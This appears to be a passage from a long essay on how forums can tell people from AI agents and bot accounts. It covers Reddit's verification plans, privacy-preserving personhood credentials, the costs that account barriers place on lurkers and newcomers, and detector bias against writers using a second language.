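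Many Reddit members welcomed labels for bots but disliked verification, and several told Huffman they would leave if the site ever required ID. According to PPC Land, one member described losing an Instagram account after Instagram mistook her for a bot. She had sent in videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Others feared malicious reports. Reddit planned to treat members' comments calling someone a bot as one of its warning signs, so a group could try to trigger checks on people whose opinions it disliked. Huffman's post didn't describe any specific protection against this.

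Alexis Ohanian, who founded Reddit with Huffman, agreed that the site had to do something about bots. But a few days before the announcement, he wrote, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors or even lurkers." A Slashdot commenter suspected that Reddit would eventually make everyone verify.

That hadn't happened by November 2026, when Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticised the site for the opposite reason, that it asks for proof only from accounts it already suspects. A bought account with a normal history may never trigger a check. If it does, the buyer can pass with a new passkey, which doesn't show who built the account. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Reddit also plans to require a login to read the site, partly to reduce automated traffic, but a login supports none of the four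 claims.

Reddit doesn't seem to have published how many accounts it has checked or how many failed. People outside the company would need those figures, with agents counted separately from members who gave up, to tell whether the checks mostly stop agents or mostly inconvenience people.

### How a private credential works

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential that lets its holder show that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company, gives each person at most one. Neither the issuer nor the sites can connect what the holder does in different places. This privacy matters because few people would discuss their health or their employer on a site that collected passport numbers to check that each member was unique. The proposal builds on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers have studied since the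 1980s.

Suppose the heating engineer wants to join a forum that requires one:

1. She shows the issuer her passport, or has her irises scanned. The issuer confirms that it hasn't enrolled her before and records the passport as used. It doesn't need to record which credential she received.
2. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key never leaves the phone. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
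3. When she joins the forum, her phone combines the private key with the forum's name to produce another number, called a nullifier. This is her pseudonym on that forum.
4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that her private key matches one of the public keys on the list without revealing which one. It also shows that she computed the nullifier from that private key.
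5. The forum checks the proof and looks up the nullifier. If the number is new, she gets an account. If the forum later bans her, it keeps the number on a list of banned members.

The nullifier comes from a formula of this kind:

nullifier = H(private key, forum)

H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs but is practically impossible to reverse. If the engineer tries to rejoin after a ban with a new email address and phone number, her nullifier is still the same, so the forum recognises it. The formula gives her an unrelated number on a forum about depression, so comparing the two forums' lists wouldn't reveal that they share a member.

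#### Proving a secret without revealing it

An example with small numbers shows how step 4 is possible. The engineer's private key is 6. Her public key is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. To prove she knows the private key, her phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. The forum replies with a random challenge, say 2. The phone answers with 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. The forum checks that 5¹⁵ and 10 × 8² leave the same remainder when divided by 23, and both leave 19.

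The forum has seen the answer 15 but not the random number 3 or the private key 6, and many other pairs of numbers would also give 15. Someone without the key could prepare a convincing reply only by guessing the challenge in advance. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. They also need a more complex proof, because this one reveals which public key is hers.

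#### From the design to World ID

World ID uses the same basic parts. Its code (*world-id-primitives 0.8.0* on docs.rs) derives each nullifier from the user, the site and the action. A forum that defines "open an account" as one action can spot a second attempt by the same person. Worldcoin, as World used to be called, promised in older documentation that even apps that collude can't link one person's nullifiers.

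If a passport-based credential derived its nullifier only from data in the passport, the government that issued the passport could calculate the same number and look for it on a forum. *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications* considers having an independent server add its own secret to the calculation. This would prevent the government from calculating the number, but the server would see every passport record and could link people to their accounts. The paper therefore favors splitting the calculation between two parties.

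Lost phones are another difficulty. If the engineer reports a lost phone and the issuer gives her a new private key, the formula above produces a new nullifier, and a forum that banned her can no longer recognize her. Issuers could protect every forum's bans by rarely replacing keys, but that would lock out people who really have lost a phone. Adler and colleagues also want credentials to expire or require regular checks, which limits the use of stolen ones but creates the same problem at each renewal. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, people can now replace their World ID keys and recover their accounts. A ban can survive a key replacement only if the nullifier depends on something that stays the same when the keys change.

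### A few accounts per person

A credential like this doesn't show who wrote a post, but it limits how many accounts one person can open:

accounts per person = issuers accepted × accounts per credential

A forum that accepts two issuers and allows one account per credential limits each person to two accounts. If each account may post ten times a day, one person can post at most 20 times a day. Without the credential rule, an operator paying the American price for text-message verification could buy enough accounts for 3,840 posts a day with $100. With the rule, the operator would need credentials from at least 192 people to post that much, and couldn't get around the limit by buying more phone numbers.

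The limit also covers votes, which text detectors can't score. Fifteen accounts voting for one brand of heat pump would need at least eight people behind them. Bans also become harder to evade, because a banned person could return only once, with a credential from the other issuer, rather than repeatedly with new email addresses.

Adler and colleagues would accept this looser limit because a single issuer would have too much power over everyone's access. They also suggest that a site could allow, say, three accounts per credential so members can keep separate pseudonyms. Honest people have reasons to want this, such as asking about a divorce without neighbours recognising the account. A manipulator could also use three accounts, but they would help far less than three hundred.

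None of this works if unverified accounts can do everything that verified ones can. A forum could let anyone post but count only verified members' votes. That would protect its rankings from fake accounts, although agents could still fill the threads.

### Rented credentials and delegated accounts

A verified person can give their account to an agent immediately after passing the check. Adler and colleagues accept this. In their example, someone hands a verified dating profile to an agent and has it deceive people, and they reply that the agent can do less damage with one profile than with many. That is a good answer to mass manipulation but a much weaker one for a forum whose members object to machine-written conversation itself. If 5% of 10,000 verified members each let an agent post twice a day, the forum gets 1,000 agent posts daily, all from accounts that belong to real people.

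A site would still need to detect automated behaviour to enforce a rule against delegation. The credential would help only with the penalty, since a member banned for using an agent can't simply open another account.

Some companies treat delegation as a legitimate use. An April 2026 press release on Business Wire describes plans to combine World ID with Human Principal, a service that links agents to the people they act for. Sites could then set one rate limit for all of a person's agents. World's October tools for banks also include agent verification, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). A credential that openly identifies an agent serves a different purpose from one that an agent uses to pass as its owner.

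Operators can also pay strangers for their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a site lets people use one credential without limit. Workers would verify account after account and hand each one to a bot. With a limit of one account per credential, the farm would need a new person for each account. If a credential cost $20 to rent, $100 would buy five accounts, compared with 384 at the text-message price.

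The $20 is a guess, since Adler and colleagues explain the risk of a market in credentials but don't measure one. The real price could be much lower because the credential's privacy protections would keep each forum from seeing sales on the others. Someone could sell verified accounts on fifty forums for $2 each and earn $100 from a single credential. A ban from a heat-pump forum wouldn't affect the other accounts, and it wouldn't bother a seller who has no interest in heat pumps.

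Repeated checks make rented accounts less convenient. According to Nusca, when people use World ID, the app compares what their phone's camera captures with the encrypted record from the Orb. If a forum required this check every month, the buyer of an account would have to find the seller again each time and perhaps pay again. Honest members would have to repeat the check too, and some would stop bothering.

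### People who can't enrol

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, so a biometric system could in principle reach more people, but users need access to a scanner. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World's strongest proof still requires a visit to an Orb.

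A general forum that required a scan by World's Orb would turn away most of its members, because many people who could enrol haven't. World had scanned about 12 million people by April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Even if all of them had used Reddit daily, they would have been about a tenth of its 121 million daily users at the end of that year. World has probably grown since then, with partners that include Tinder and DocuSign, but Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) still described it in April 2026 as struggling to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

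Issuers could instead let existing members vouch for new ones, which requires neither documents nor scanners. Adler and colleagues warn that vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that they are unique, because a person's coworkers and football team might vouch for them separately. Adler and colleagues also think credentials are less likely to exclude people if sites require them only for extra features. This is sensible, but it weakens a forum's limit on accounts, because people who skip the credential can still open as many basic accounts as before.

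### The issuer's power

Forums have to trust that an issuer enrols only real people. A dishonest issuer could add 10,000 invented public keys to a list of 12 million and use them to open accounts. The zero-knowledge proof would make this hard to notice, because a forum learns only that a key is on the list. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, which could uncover the false keys, and a choice of issuers, which would let forums drop one issuer without shutting out all their verified members.

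World has a financial interest in growth. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the foundation raised the money in July by selling World's own cryptocurrency. Adler and colleagues caution that such tokens can complicate the relationship between an issuer and the people who hold its credentials. Two of their paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI, and an employee of Tools for Humanity, World's developer, contributed to its ideas, but the paper doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

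Regulators in several countries have investigated World's handling of personal data. Some restricted the company, and a few of those restrictions have since ended. World's supporters reply that its cryptography avoids a central database of individuals and that the company can't read the encrypted records. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "Everything is open source and auditable." Published designs let experts look for flaws, but as Adler and colleagues point out, they don't fully establish whether a particular scanner matches its design, and someone standing in front of an Orb has no way to check.

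### Anonymous speech

People use Reddit to confess secrets, ask about sensitive subjects and expose wrongdoing at work. Some may stop if they have to scan an eye or a passport first, because even if the cryptography works perfectly, they can't verify that themselves. Their caution is partly justified, since sites can still recognise people with credentials by their browser or other traces. Governments could also refuse credentials to dissidents. If readers came to distrust unverified accounts, the dissidents' posts would lose credibility even on sites that didn't require a credential.

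Adler and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse. If agents overwhelm forums that have no private way to check that users are human, the owners may demand government ID and link every post to a legal name. This argument is good when a forum already plans to check documents, because it would learn much less about its members from a credential. The argument is weaker for a small forum that asks only for an email address and whose moderators can still cope.

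A credential also makes wrongful bans more serious. Today, someone banned by mistake can usually open another account. With one credential and one account per person, they can't return unless a moderator accepts their appeal. An operator with a rented credential would lose $20, while the engineer could permanently lose access to the heat-pump forum because a detector wrongly flagged her tidied grammar.

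## What do these barriers cost lurkers and newcomers?

Someone who has only read a forum, unlike an engineer with years of posts, has no history to point to when appealing a wrongful ban. In *Who goes there?*, kellenbetts (2026) describes reading Reddit on and off for years without an account, then opening one to share an essay about a 200-mile run in the Alps. He messaged a subreddit's moderators to ask permission, waited 24 hours without a reply, and posted the link. Reddit's filters removed it within seconds. He then tried to build a reputation by answering questions, including one about trail races in France, for which he listed races with links to their websites. When he looked at his profile while logged out, he found that Reddit had banned his day-old account.

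He reports no explanation from Reddit. Claude and ChatGPT, which had also advised him on how to post, suggested that the filters took him for a spammer or a bot. That guess is plausible because his account had no karma or history and was posting links, so it looked like a new agent account. His years of reading left no trace because he hadn't logged in. kellenbetts contrasts his ban with the University of Zurich's 34 accounts, which he says raised no alarm, but Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them.

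### How many people only read

Most members of most forums rarely post. A common rule of thumb, which the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularised in 2006, is that 90% of members only read, 9% post now and then, and 1% write most of the content. The real shares vary a lot. Around 2000, Blair Nonnecke and Jenny Preece found that about 46% of members of health-support email lists had posted nothing in 12 weeks, compared with 82% on software-support lists. In a later survey, lurkers most often said they didn't need to post. Others wanted to learn how the group worked first.

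Lurkers start posting when they have a particular reason to, such as owning the heat pump under discussion or noticing a mistake in an answer. If a forum has 9,000 lurkers and one in 20 has something to say in a given year, that makes 450 first posts a year, or about nine a week. Many of these people will never write a second post, so a 100-karma threshold prevents their contribution rather than delaying it.

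### When wikis began to require accounts

Researchers can rarely measure what a barrier does, because most forums have always had one. Wikis are more useful, since many let anyone edit without signing up. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom) that suddenly began to require accounts. They compared the weeks just before and just after the change, allowing for each wiki's own trend. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki.

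| Per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |

The typical wiki lost 208 good edits to avoid 34 bad ones, about six for each. The barrier stopped a larger share of the bad edits, but good edits were much more common. Because of the same base-rate problem, a barrier that stops 77% of unwanted posts and 34% of wanted ones will stop more wanted posts than unwanted ones unless at least 31% of all posts are unwanted. A forum might still accept that trade, because one successful scam can do more harm than losing six small corrections.

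People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, although they only had to log in as usual. Hill and Shaw think that edits by strangers, even poor ones, had prompted regular members to respond. Something similar probably happens on forums, where regulars rely on newcomers for questions to answer.

The estimates may overstate how much vandalism the change prevented. The wikis' administrators chose when to make it, and if they acted during a wave of vandalism, some of it might have died down anyway. The study had no comparison wikis, and its results varied, with lasting edits falling on 86 wikis but rising on 50. It is also weak evidence of how much a forum that faces agents would benefit. A casual vandal may not bother to register, but an agent's operator will, so a forum could lose the good posts without getting rid of nearly as many bad ones.

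### Wikipedia's lost newcomers

Other newcomers get past the sign-up page and then have their work rejected. English Wikipedia's active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues tested whether newcomers had got worse or the community had started treating them worse. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and had volunteers rate the newcomers' first edits without seeing the dates.

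About 80% of newcomers in early 2006 were acting in good faith, and that share then stayed fairly steady. Between early 2006 and early 2007, however, the share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Undone edits can explain only part of that fall. About 12 more newcomers in every 100 had an edit undone. If a quarter of those 12 would otherwise have stayed, and all 12 left, retention would have dropped by three percentage points, not 14. Halfaker and colleagues also found that people left after others deleted their new articles, and that retention was falling over time for reasons their model didn't capture. Each half-year's figures come from only about 80 good-faith newcomers.

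Much of the rejection came through software. In the University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*, Halfaker says newcomers now have to get past an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection". Huggle, for example, shows a volunteer one suspicious edit after another and lets them undo each with a click. When newcomers tried to discuss an undone edit, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 56% in 2010 for editors who had undone the edit by hand. Good-faith newcomers were also less likely to stay if someone had used a tool to reject them, though the evidence for this extra effect is barely strong enough to rule out chance.

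### Removals on Reddit

Recent evidence from Reddit suggests that automation itself may not be what drives people away. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation notices sent to 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. They used account names to work out whether each notice came from a bot, a moderator's personal account or a shared moderator-team account. Users were least likely to cut back sharply on posting after a notice from a bot and most likely to after one from a team account.

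One possible reason is that bots mostly enforce simple rules, such as how to format a title, while people handle the arguments. The two studies also cover different experiences. Every removal Zhou and colleagues counted came with an explanation to the user, whereas Huggle users mostly ignored newcomers who asked for one. kellenbetts saw only a notice that Reddit's filters had removed his post, and he discovered the ban himself. The measure also works poorly for first-time posters, who have no earlier activity to cut back on.

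Accounts with little history have more of their posts removed. According to *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), the odds of removal by moderation were 71.5% higher for content from throwaway accounts, which people open for a single purpose, than for content from identified accounts. If moderators removed 10% of what identified accounts posted, they would remove about 16% of what throwaways posted. Some of the difference may be deserved, since throwaways suit people who plan to break the rules as well as people asking about private matters such as a divorce.

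A cool reception may discourage newcomers even when nobody removes their posts. *All Who Wander* (2015) reports that Reddit users' first posts scored better in communities they returned to than in those where they posted only once. But *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) found the opposite pattern on r/changemyview, where people who commented only once had received fewer downvotes than others got on their first comments. People who enjoy arguing may come back because someone disagreed with them, which can't happen if a filter hides their post.

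### Would a score be fairer than account age?

Karma and account age are crude signs of trouble, so a forum could try to treat newcomers more fairly by scoring what they write. Wikipedia has tried something similar with ORES, a machine-learning system that estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging. Patrollers, the volunteers who check recent edits, can turn on coloured flags based on these estimates. They also see whether the editor has an account and a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. A missing user page often means the editor is new.

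TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied the flags on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A flag appears only when an edit's score passes a set threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are nearly equal in quality, so if patrollers undo many more of those just above it, the flag is the likely cause.

| Flag | Editor | Undone just below the threshold | Undone just above it |
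|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Has an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Has an account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, patrollers were about three times as likely to undo a borderline edit if its author had no account. With the "maybe damaging" flag, they were only 1.3 times as likely. Patrollers had apparently been lenient with registered editors and checked their edits more closely when they saw the flag. This is fairer, but patrollers also undid edits by people without accounts more often when those edits were flagged.

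The extra reversals don't seem to have been careless. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor restored an edit that a patroller had undone. For people without accounts, the rate fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.1% to 2.8%. This measure includes only mistakes that someone noticed, though, and few people look out for editors they don't know.

The flag made patrollers 2.4 times as likely to undo edits by registered editors without a user page, up from 1.4 times. The researchers aren't sure why. ORES is somewhat biased against these editors, but it is more biased against people without accounts, and the gap narrowed for them. Flags may replace some of the cues that patrollers use and reinforce others.

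A forum that shows moderators an AI score next to an account's age could have the same problem. A score of 60% might look like a fluke on a ten-year-old account and like proof on a new one. The forum could hide age and karma until the moderator has read the post and made a first judgement. But moderators would still need to see the account's past posts, which are some of their best evidence, and a newcomer's empty history would then show that the account is new.

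Thresholds are also unfair because two almost identical posts can get very different treatment if one scores just above the cutoff. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest sorting posts by score instead, so that moderators review the most suspicious first. Huggle already sorts posts this way, so a fairer order evidently doesn't guarantee that newcomers get an answer. ORES predicts damage rather than machine authorship, so AI detectors may have different biases, particularly against people writing in a second language.

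### Losses that nobody records

The Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, a summary of Hill and Shaw's study, calls the loss of good edits "usually hidden". Moderators can see the spam they have removed, but not the person who read "your account is too new" and left. That person has no standing in the community and little reason to dispute the block for the sake of one post.

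Some people don't know there is anything to appeal. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) describes a community that made new accounts wait 24 hours before posting and kept its AutoModerator rules secret. Members were often confused when legitimate posts disappeared.

As with BotDefense's bans, successful appeals therefore reveal only some of a barrier's mistakes. If a threshold blocks first posts from 200 agents and 100 people in a month, and only five of the people appeal successfully, the forum would record an error rate below 2%, even though a third of the blocks were mistakes.

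To estimate how many good posts its threshold blocks, a forum could exempt a random one in ten new accounts and have moderators read what they post. If most of those posts are good, the threshold is blocking good posts from the other new accounts. The test would let in about a tenth of the agents that the threshold normally stops, and it wouldn't count people who were put off by the sign-up page.

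### What the remedies cost moderators

A forum can hold first posts for review instead of rejecting them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) examines 17 Wikipedia editions that hid edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer approved them. The review queue kept most bad edits out of public view and did little harm to retention. Before the queue existed, 67% of one group of registered newcomers came back to edit again within 60 days, and the queue lowered that rate by about 2%.

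Delays could do more damage on a forum than on Wikipedia. The German Wikipedia has nearly 20,000 reviewers, and edits by people without accounts wait a median of two hours for review. The Russian edition has about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. An edit to an encyclopedia article is still useful after two weeks, but someone asking a forum about a frozen heat pump will have called an engineer by then.

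Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, compared 8,767 Facebook groups that started reviewing everybody's posts with similar groups that didn't. Published posts fell from about 80 a day to 30. Leaders approved around 63% of submissions, but members also submitted less, with attempts falling from 76 a day to 58 within four weeks. The remaining posts attracted more comments each. The share of leaders' time in the group spent on moderation tools rose from a quarter to almost half, and the groups tended to appoint more leaders. The study doesn't separate newcomers from other members.

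Reviewing only first posts takes moderators much less time, at least until agents arrive. At a minute each, the nine first posts a week from lurkers in the earlier example would take nine minutes. If agents added 100 posts a day, the queue would take nearly 12 hours a week, more than many volunteers spend on all their moderating. A classifier could help sort the queue, but it would carry the risks for newcomers described above.

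Telling people the rules before they post saves work for both posters and moderators. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested a Reddit feature that checks a draft against a subreddit's rules and tells the writer what to change. Moderators have to write the rules, but they don't have to explain them again to each person. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Reddit, randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 subreddits to write with or without the feature. With it, AutoModerator removed 35% fewer posts, members reported 9% fewer, and 6% more posts were still up after 72 hours. Newcomers and veterans benefited about equally, although neither group became more active afterwards.

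Explanations help most when people can act on them. On r/nosleep, a subreddit for horror stories, newcomers who broke a rule could fix their story and submit it again, according to *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016). Someone with too little karma has nothing to fix, but they could at least learn from a clear message how much they need. Agents' operators would learn this too, but an agent can pass a typical threshold in days whether or not its operator knows the number, so keeping it secret probably hurts people more than agents.

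Discourse gives members credit for reading. This takes no moderator time and is the only one of these remedies that rewards what lurkers already do. A member who has logged in to read for years could post at once, while a new agent account would have to wait until it had made enough visits. But software can earn the credit too, and people who read without an account, like kellenbetts, get none.

An appeal to a human moderator can help with mistakes that the other remedies miss. Moderators on r/changemyview usually reply to comments they remove with the reason and instructions for appealing, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). If one in 20 people appeals and each appeal takes five minutes, moderators spend 25 minutes on appeals for every 100 removals. Appeals take little time in total because so few people make them, which also means they correct few of the mistakes.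 A button for requesting human review would lead more people to appeal instead of giving up, but agents could use it too.

Moderators who let a newcomer in can also help them stay within the rules by upvoting a good first post, which takes only a second. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) reports that people on Reddit broke fewer norms after receiving upvotes, and that the effect was stronger for newer accounts.

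## Are non-native writers wrongly flagged?

Like other newcomers, those who write in a second language have no posting history to show that they are human, and their wording may also count against them. Early detectors relied on perplexity, so they treated predictable text as a sign of a machine. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so they more often choose words that a language model rates as likely. A native speaker might complain that a heat pump has "gone and iced itself solid again". A learner is more likely to write "my heat pump has a problem with ice", which is clear and correct but easy to predict.

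### The TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence of this bias dates from the first months of ChatGPT. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays but about 5% of the American ones. Only two TOEFL essays escaped all seven detectors. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, whose wording was more predictable than that of the rest.

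To test whether vocabulary was responsible, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays to read as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

The change in the TOEFL essays is the better evidence. ChatGPT had altered both sets, so some flags on the simplified American essays may have been correct. But the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had added its own words, which is hard to explain unless the detectors were reacting to vocabulary. The original comparison between the two groups is weaker because the writers differed in age and subject as well as first language. Liang and colleagues also acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors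 relied on GPT-2, already an old model.

### Newer detectors

Developers can reduce this bias by training a detector on writing by English learners. *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) explains that Pangram does this, and also trains on informal text from social media and English text from foreign websites. The company tested its detector on 25,021 learners' texts that it had kept out of training, and the detector wrongly flagged eight (0.032%).

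Emi considers this rate not significantly higher than Pangram's general rate of 0.01%. But at 0.01%, the test should have produced two or three errors, and the probability of eight or more is below 1%. Some bias may therefore remain, though three errors in 10,000 texts would still be a very good result.

Other companies' figures are higher. Emi says GPTZero reports that it wrongly flagged one of the 91 TOEFL essays and marked six more as possibly AI-written. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, wrongly flagged 1.4% of non-native texts and 1.3% of native ones, counting only texts of at least 300 words. Those rates don't apply to most forum comments, which are much shorter. In shorter texts, Turnitin found a significant gap between the two groups, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

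Researchers outside these companies have mostly tested free detectors. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 of them on 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of whom were learning English. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, but the effect was usually small. More accurate detectors tended to be less biased. The largest gap came from a version of DeTeCtive that was no better than guessing at telling human essays from machine ones. Desklib, the most accurate detector, had almost no gap.

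Seven detectors flagged essays by non-White learners significantly more often than other students' essays, while only one did so for White learners. This difference may partly reflect sample size, because the collection held nearly eight times as many essays by non-White learners, and a larger sample makes a gap of the same size easier to detect.

The choice of free detector matters a great deal. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free detectors on documents that non-native English speakers sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three researchers works. The table compares original documents from 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote without a chatbot, with the versions that Wordvice's human editors corrected.

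| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Park and colleagues used the same threshold for every detector, and better thresholds would lower some of the worst figures. They also had no documents by native speakers for comparison, so the table can't show how much of the error is bias. Binoculars' excellent record is of limited use because it missed almost all the machine-written posts in the *CrisisFake* test.

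### Does better English help?

Human editing raised one detector's false-positive rate and lowered another's, so a writer can't predict whether better English will help. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) partly explains this. Correcting only the grammar of non-native essays raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the increase that the same treatment produced in fluent native writing.

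This can be reconciled with Liang and colleagues' finding that richer English lowered the scores, because correcting mistakes makes a text easier to predict, while unusual words make it harder. A learner who writes plain English without mistakes may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who makes many.

Native speakers are wrongly flagged too. At a setting that produced 1% false alarms on informal human text, Smirnov's main detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native-speaking students. Learners' essays were much easier to tell apart from machine text. On this evidence, detectors of this type are more likely to flag conventional, careful prose, whether or not the writer is a native speaker.

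Forum comments are usually informal, and the evidence conflicts on how detectors treat such writing. Smirnov found almost no false flags on dialect text, but *BAID* (2025), a benchmark of detector bias, reports that detectors disproportionately penalise dialect and informal English.

Independent tests of commercial detectors rarely record the writer's first language. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts, including Reddit posts. Epoch AI's test used human passages from well-known authors. Neither test separated native from non-native writers.

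None of these tests therefore measured how often a current commercial detector wrongly flags short forum comments by people writing in a second language. A forum could measure this by running a detector on its comments from before 2022 and counting the errors separately for members who have mentioned that English isn't their first language. The forum would need thousands of these members' comments, because finding no errors in 300 would still be compatible with an error rate of 1%.

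### When the flag is correct

Even a perfectly unbiased detector would flag many second-language writers, because they use models to translate or polish what they write. Suppose a forum user asks about a defrost fault that an installer in Kraków has repaired twenty times. The installer writes his answer in Polish and has a chatbot translate it. A flag on his comment would be accurate, since the model chose every English word, but removing the comment could deprive the forum of its best answer.

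Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how often text polished by AI is flagged. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero had flagged. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. The instructions allowed the model to rewrite freely, so correcting only the grammar might trigger fewer flags.

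Polishing had a similar effect on letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the originals as human but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them, according to Du and Koga (2025) in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), who worked on the study, note in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* that the rates after polishing were similar for authors in the United States and in three Asian countries. Du and Koga object that an American address doesn't show that someone grew up speaking English, which makes the comparison less clear. The detectors were also more likely to flag the Asian authors' letters from 2024 than those from 2020, probably because more of these authors now use AI.

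For a forum that uses a good detector, second-language writers polishing their comments with a model is probably a much larger problem than detector bias. If these writers post 1,000 comments and have a model polish 300 of them, Pangram would flag 192 of the polished comments at its 64% rate. At its 0.032% rate for learners' own writing, it would flag fewer than one of the other 700 on average. Both rates come from longer and more formal texts, but the true rates for comments would have to be very different to reverse this result.

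Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict for text that seems partly human and partly AI. This verdict is less reliable than an "AI" verdict, though it might seem useful for finding polished comments. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI. Counting "mixed" verdicts as well raised the false-positive rates and made Pangram's much higher. A forum that acted on "mixed" verdicts would therefore penalise more people who hadn't used a model.

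People who openly use a model to polish their writing are also easier to catch than people who disguise it. When Karr and colleagues ran the model's abstracts through a commercial rewriting tool, the two detectors caught at most 4% of them. A ban that relies on a detector would therefore mainly affect people who don't try to hide their use of a model.

### Where three sites draw the line

Hacker News, LessWrong and Wikipedia all object to machine-written text, but they treat help with language differently.

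| Site | Fixing grammar with a model | Rewriting with a model | Translating with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News comments | Banned, though moderators promise caution | Banned | The rule doesn't mention it |
| LessWrong | Allowed | Needs a label | The policy doesn't mention it |
| Wikipedia articles | Allowed on one's own text | Banned | Allowed from another language's Wikipedia |

On Hacker News, dang defended the ban as a way to protect people from attacks over a chatbot's phrasing, particularly "people worried about their English". A member called edanm replied that AI editing is especially valuable to these people, and asked whether getting a synonym from a model would break the rule. Another member, BeetleB, pointed out that nobody notices good AI editing, so the comments that readers recognise and attack may be a small minority of those edited by a model.

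BeetleB's point weakens the case for the ban, because dang was arguing from the exchanges that had gone badly. A warning would give members the same useful advice without forbidding anything. The ban also gives accusers a rule to cite, and BeetleB would have preferred a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop". But a member who follows dang's advice and posts imperfect English avoids those attacks. Nobody knows how many people decide not to post instead, since a forum has no record of them.

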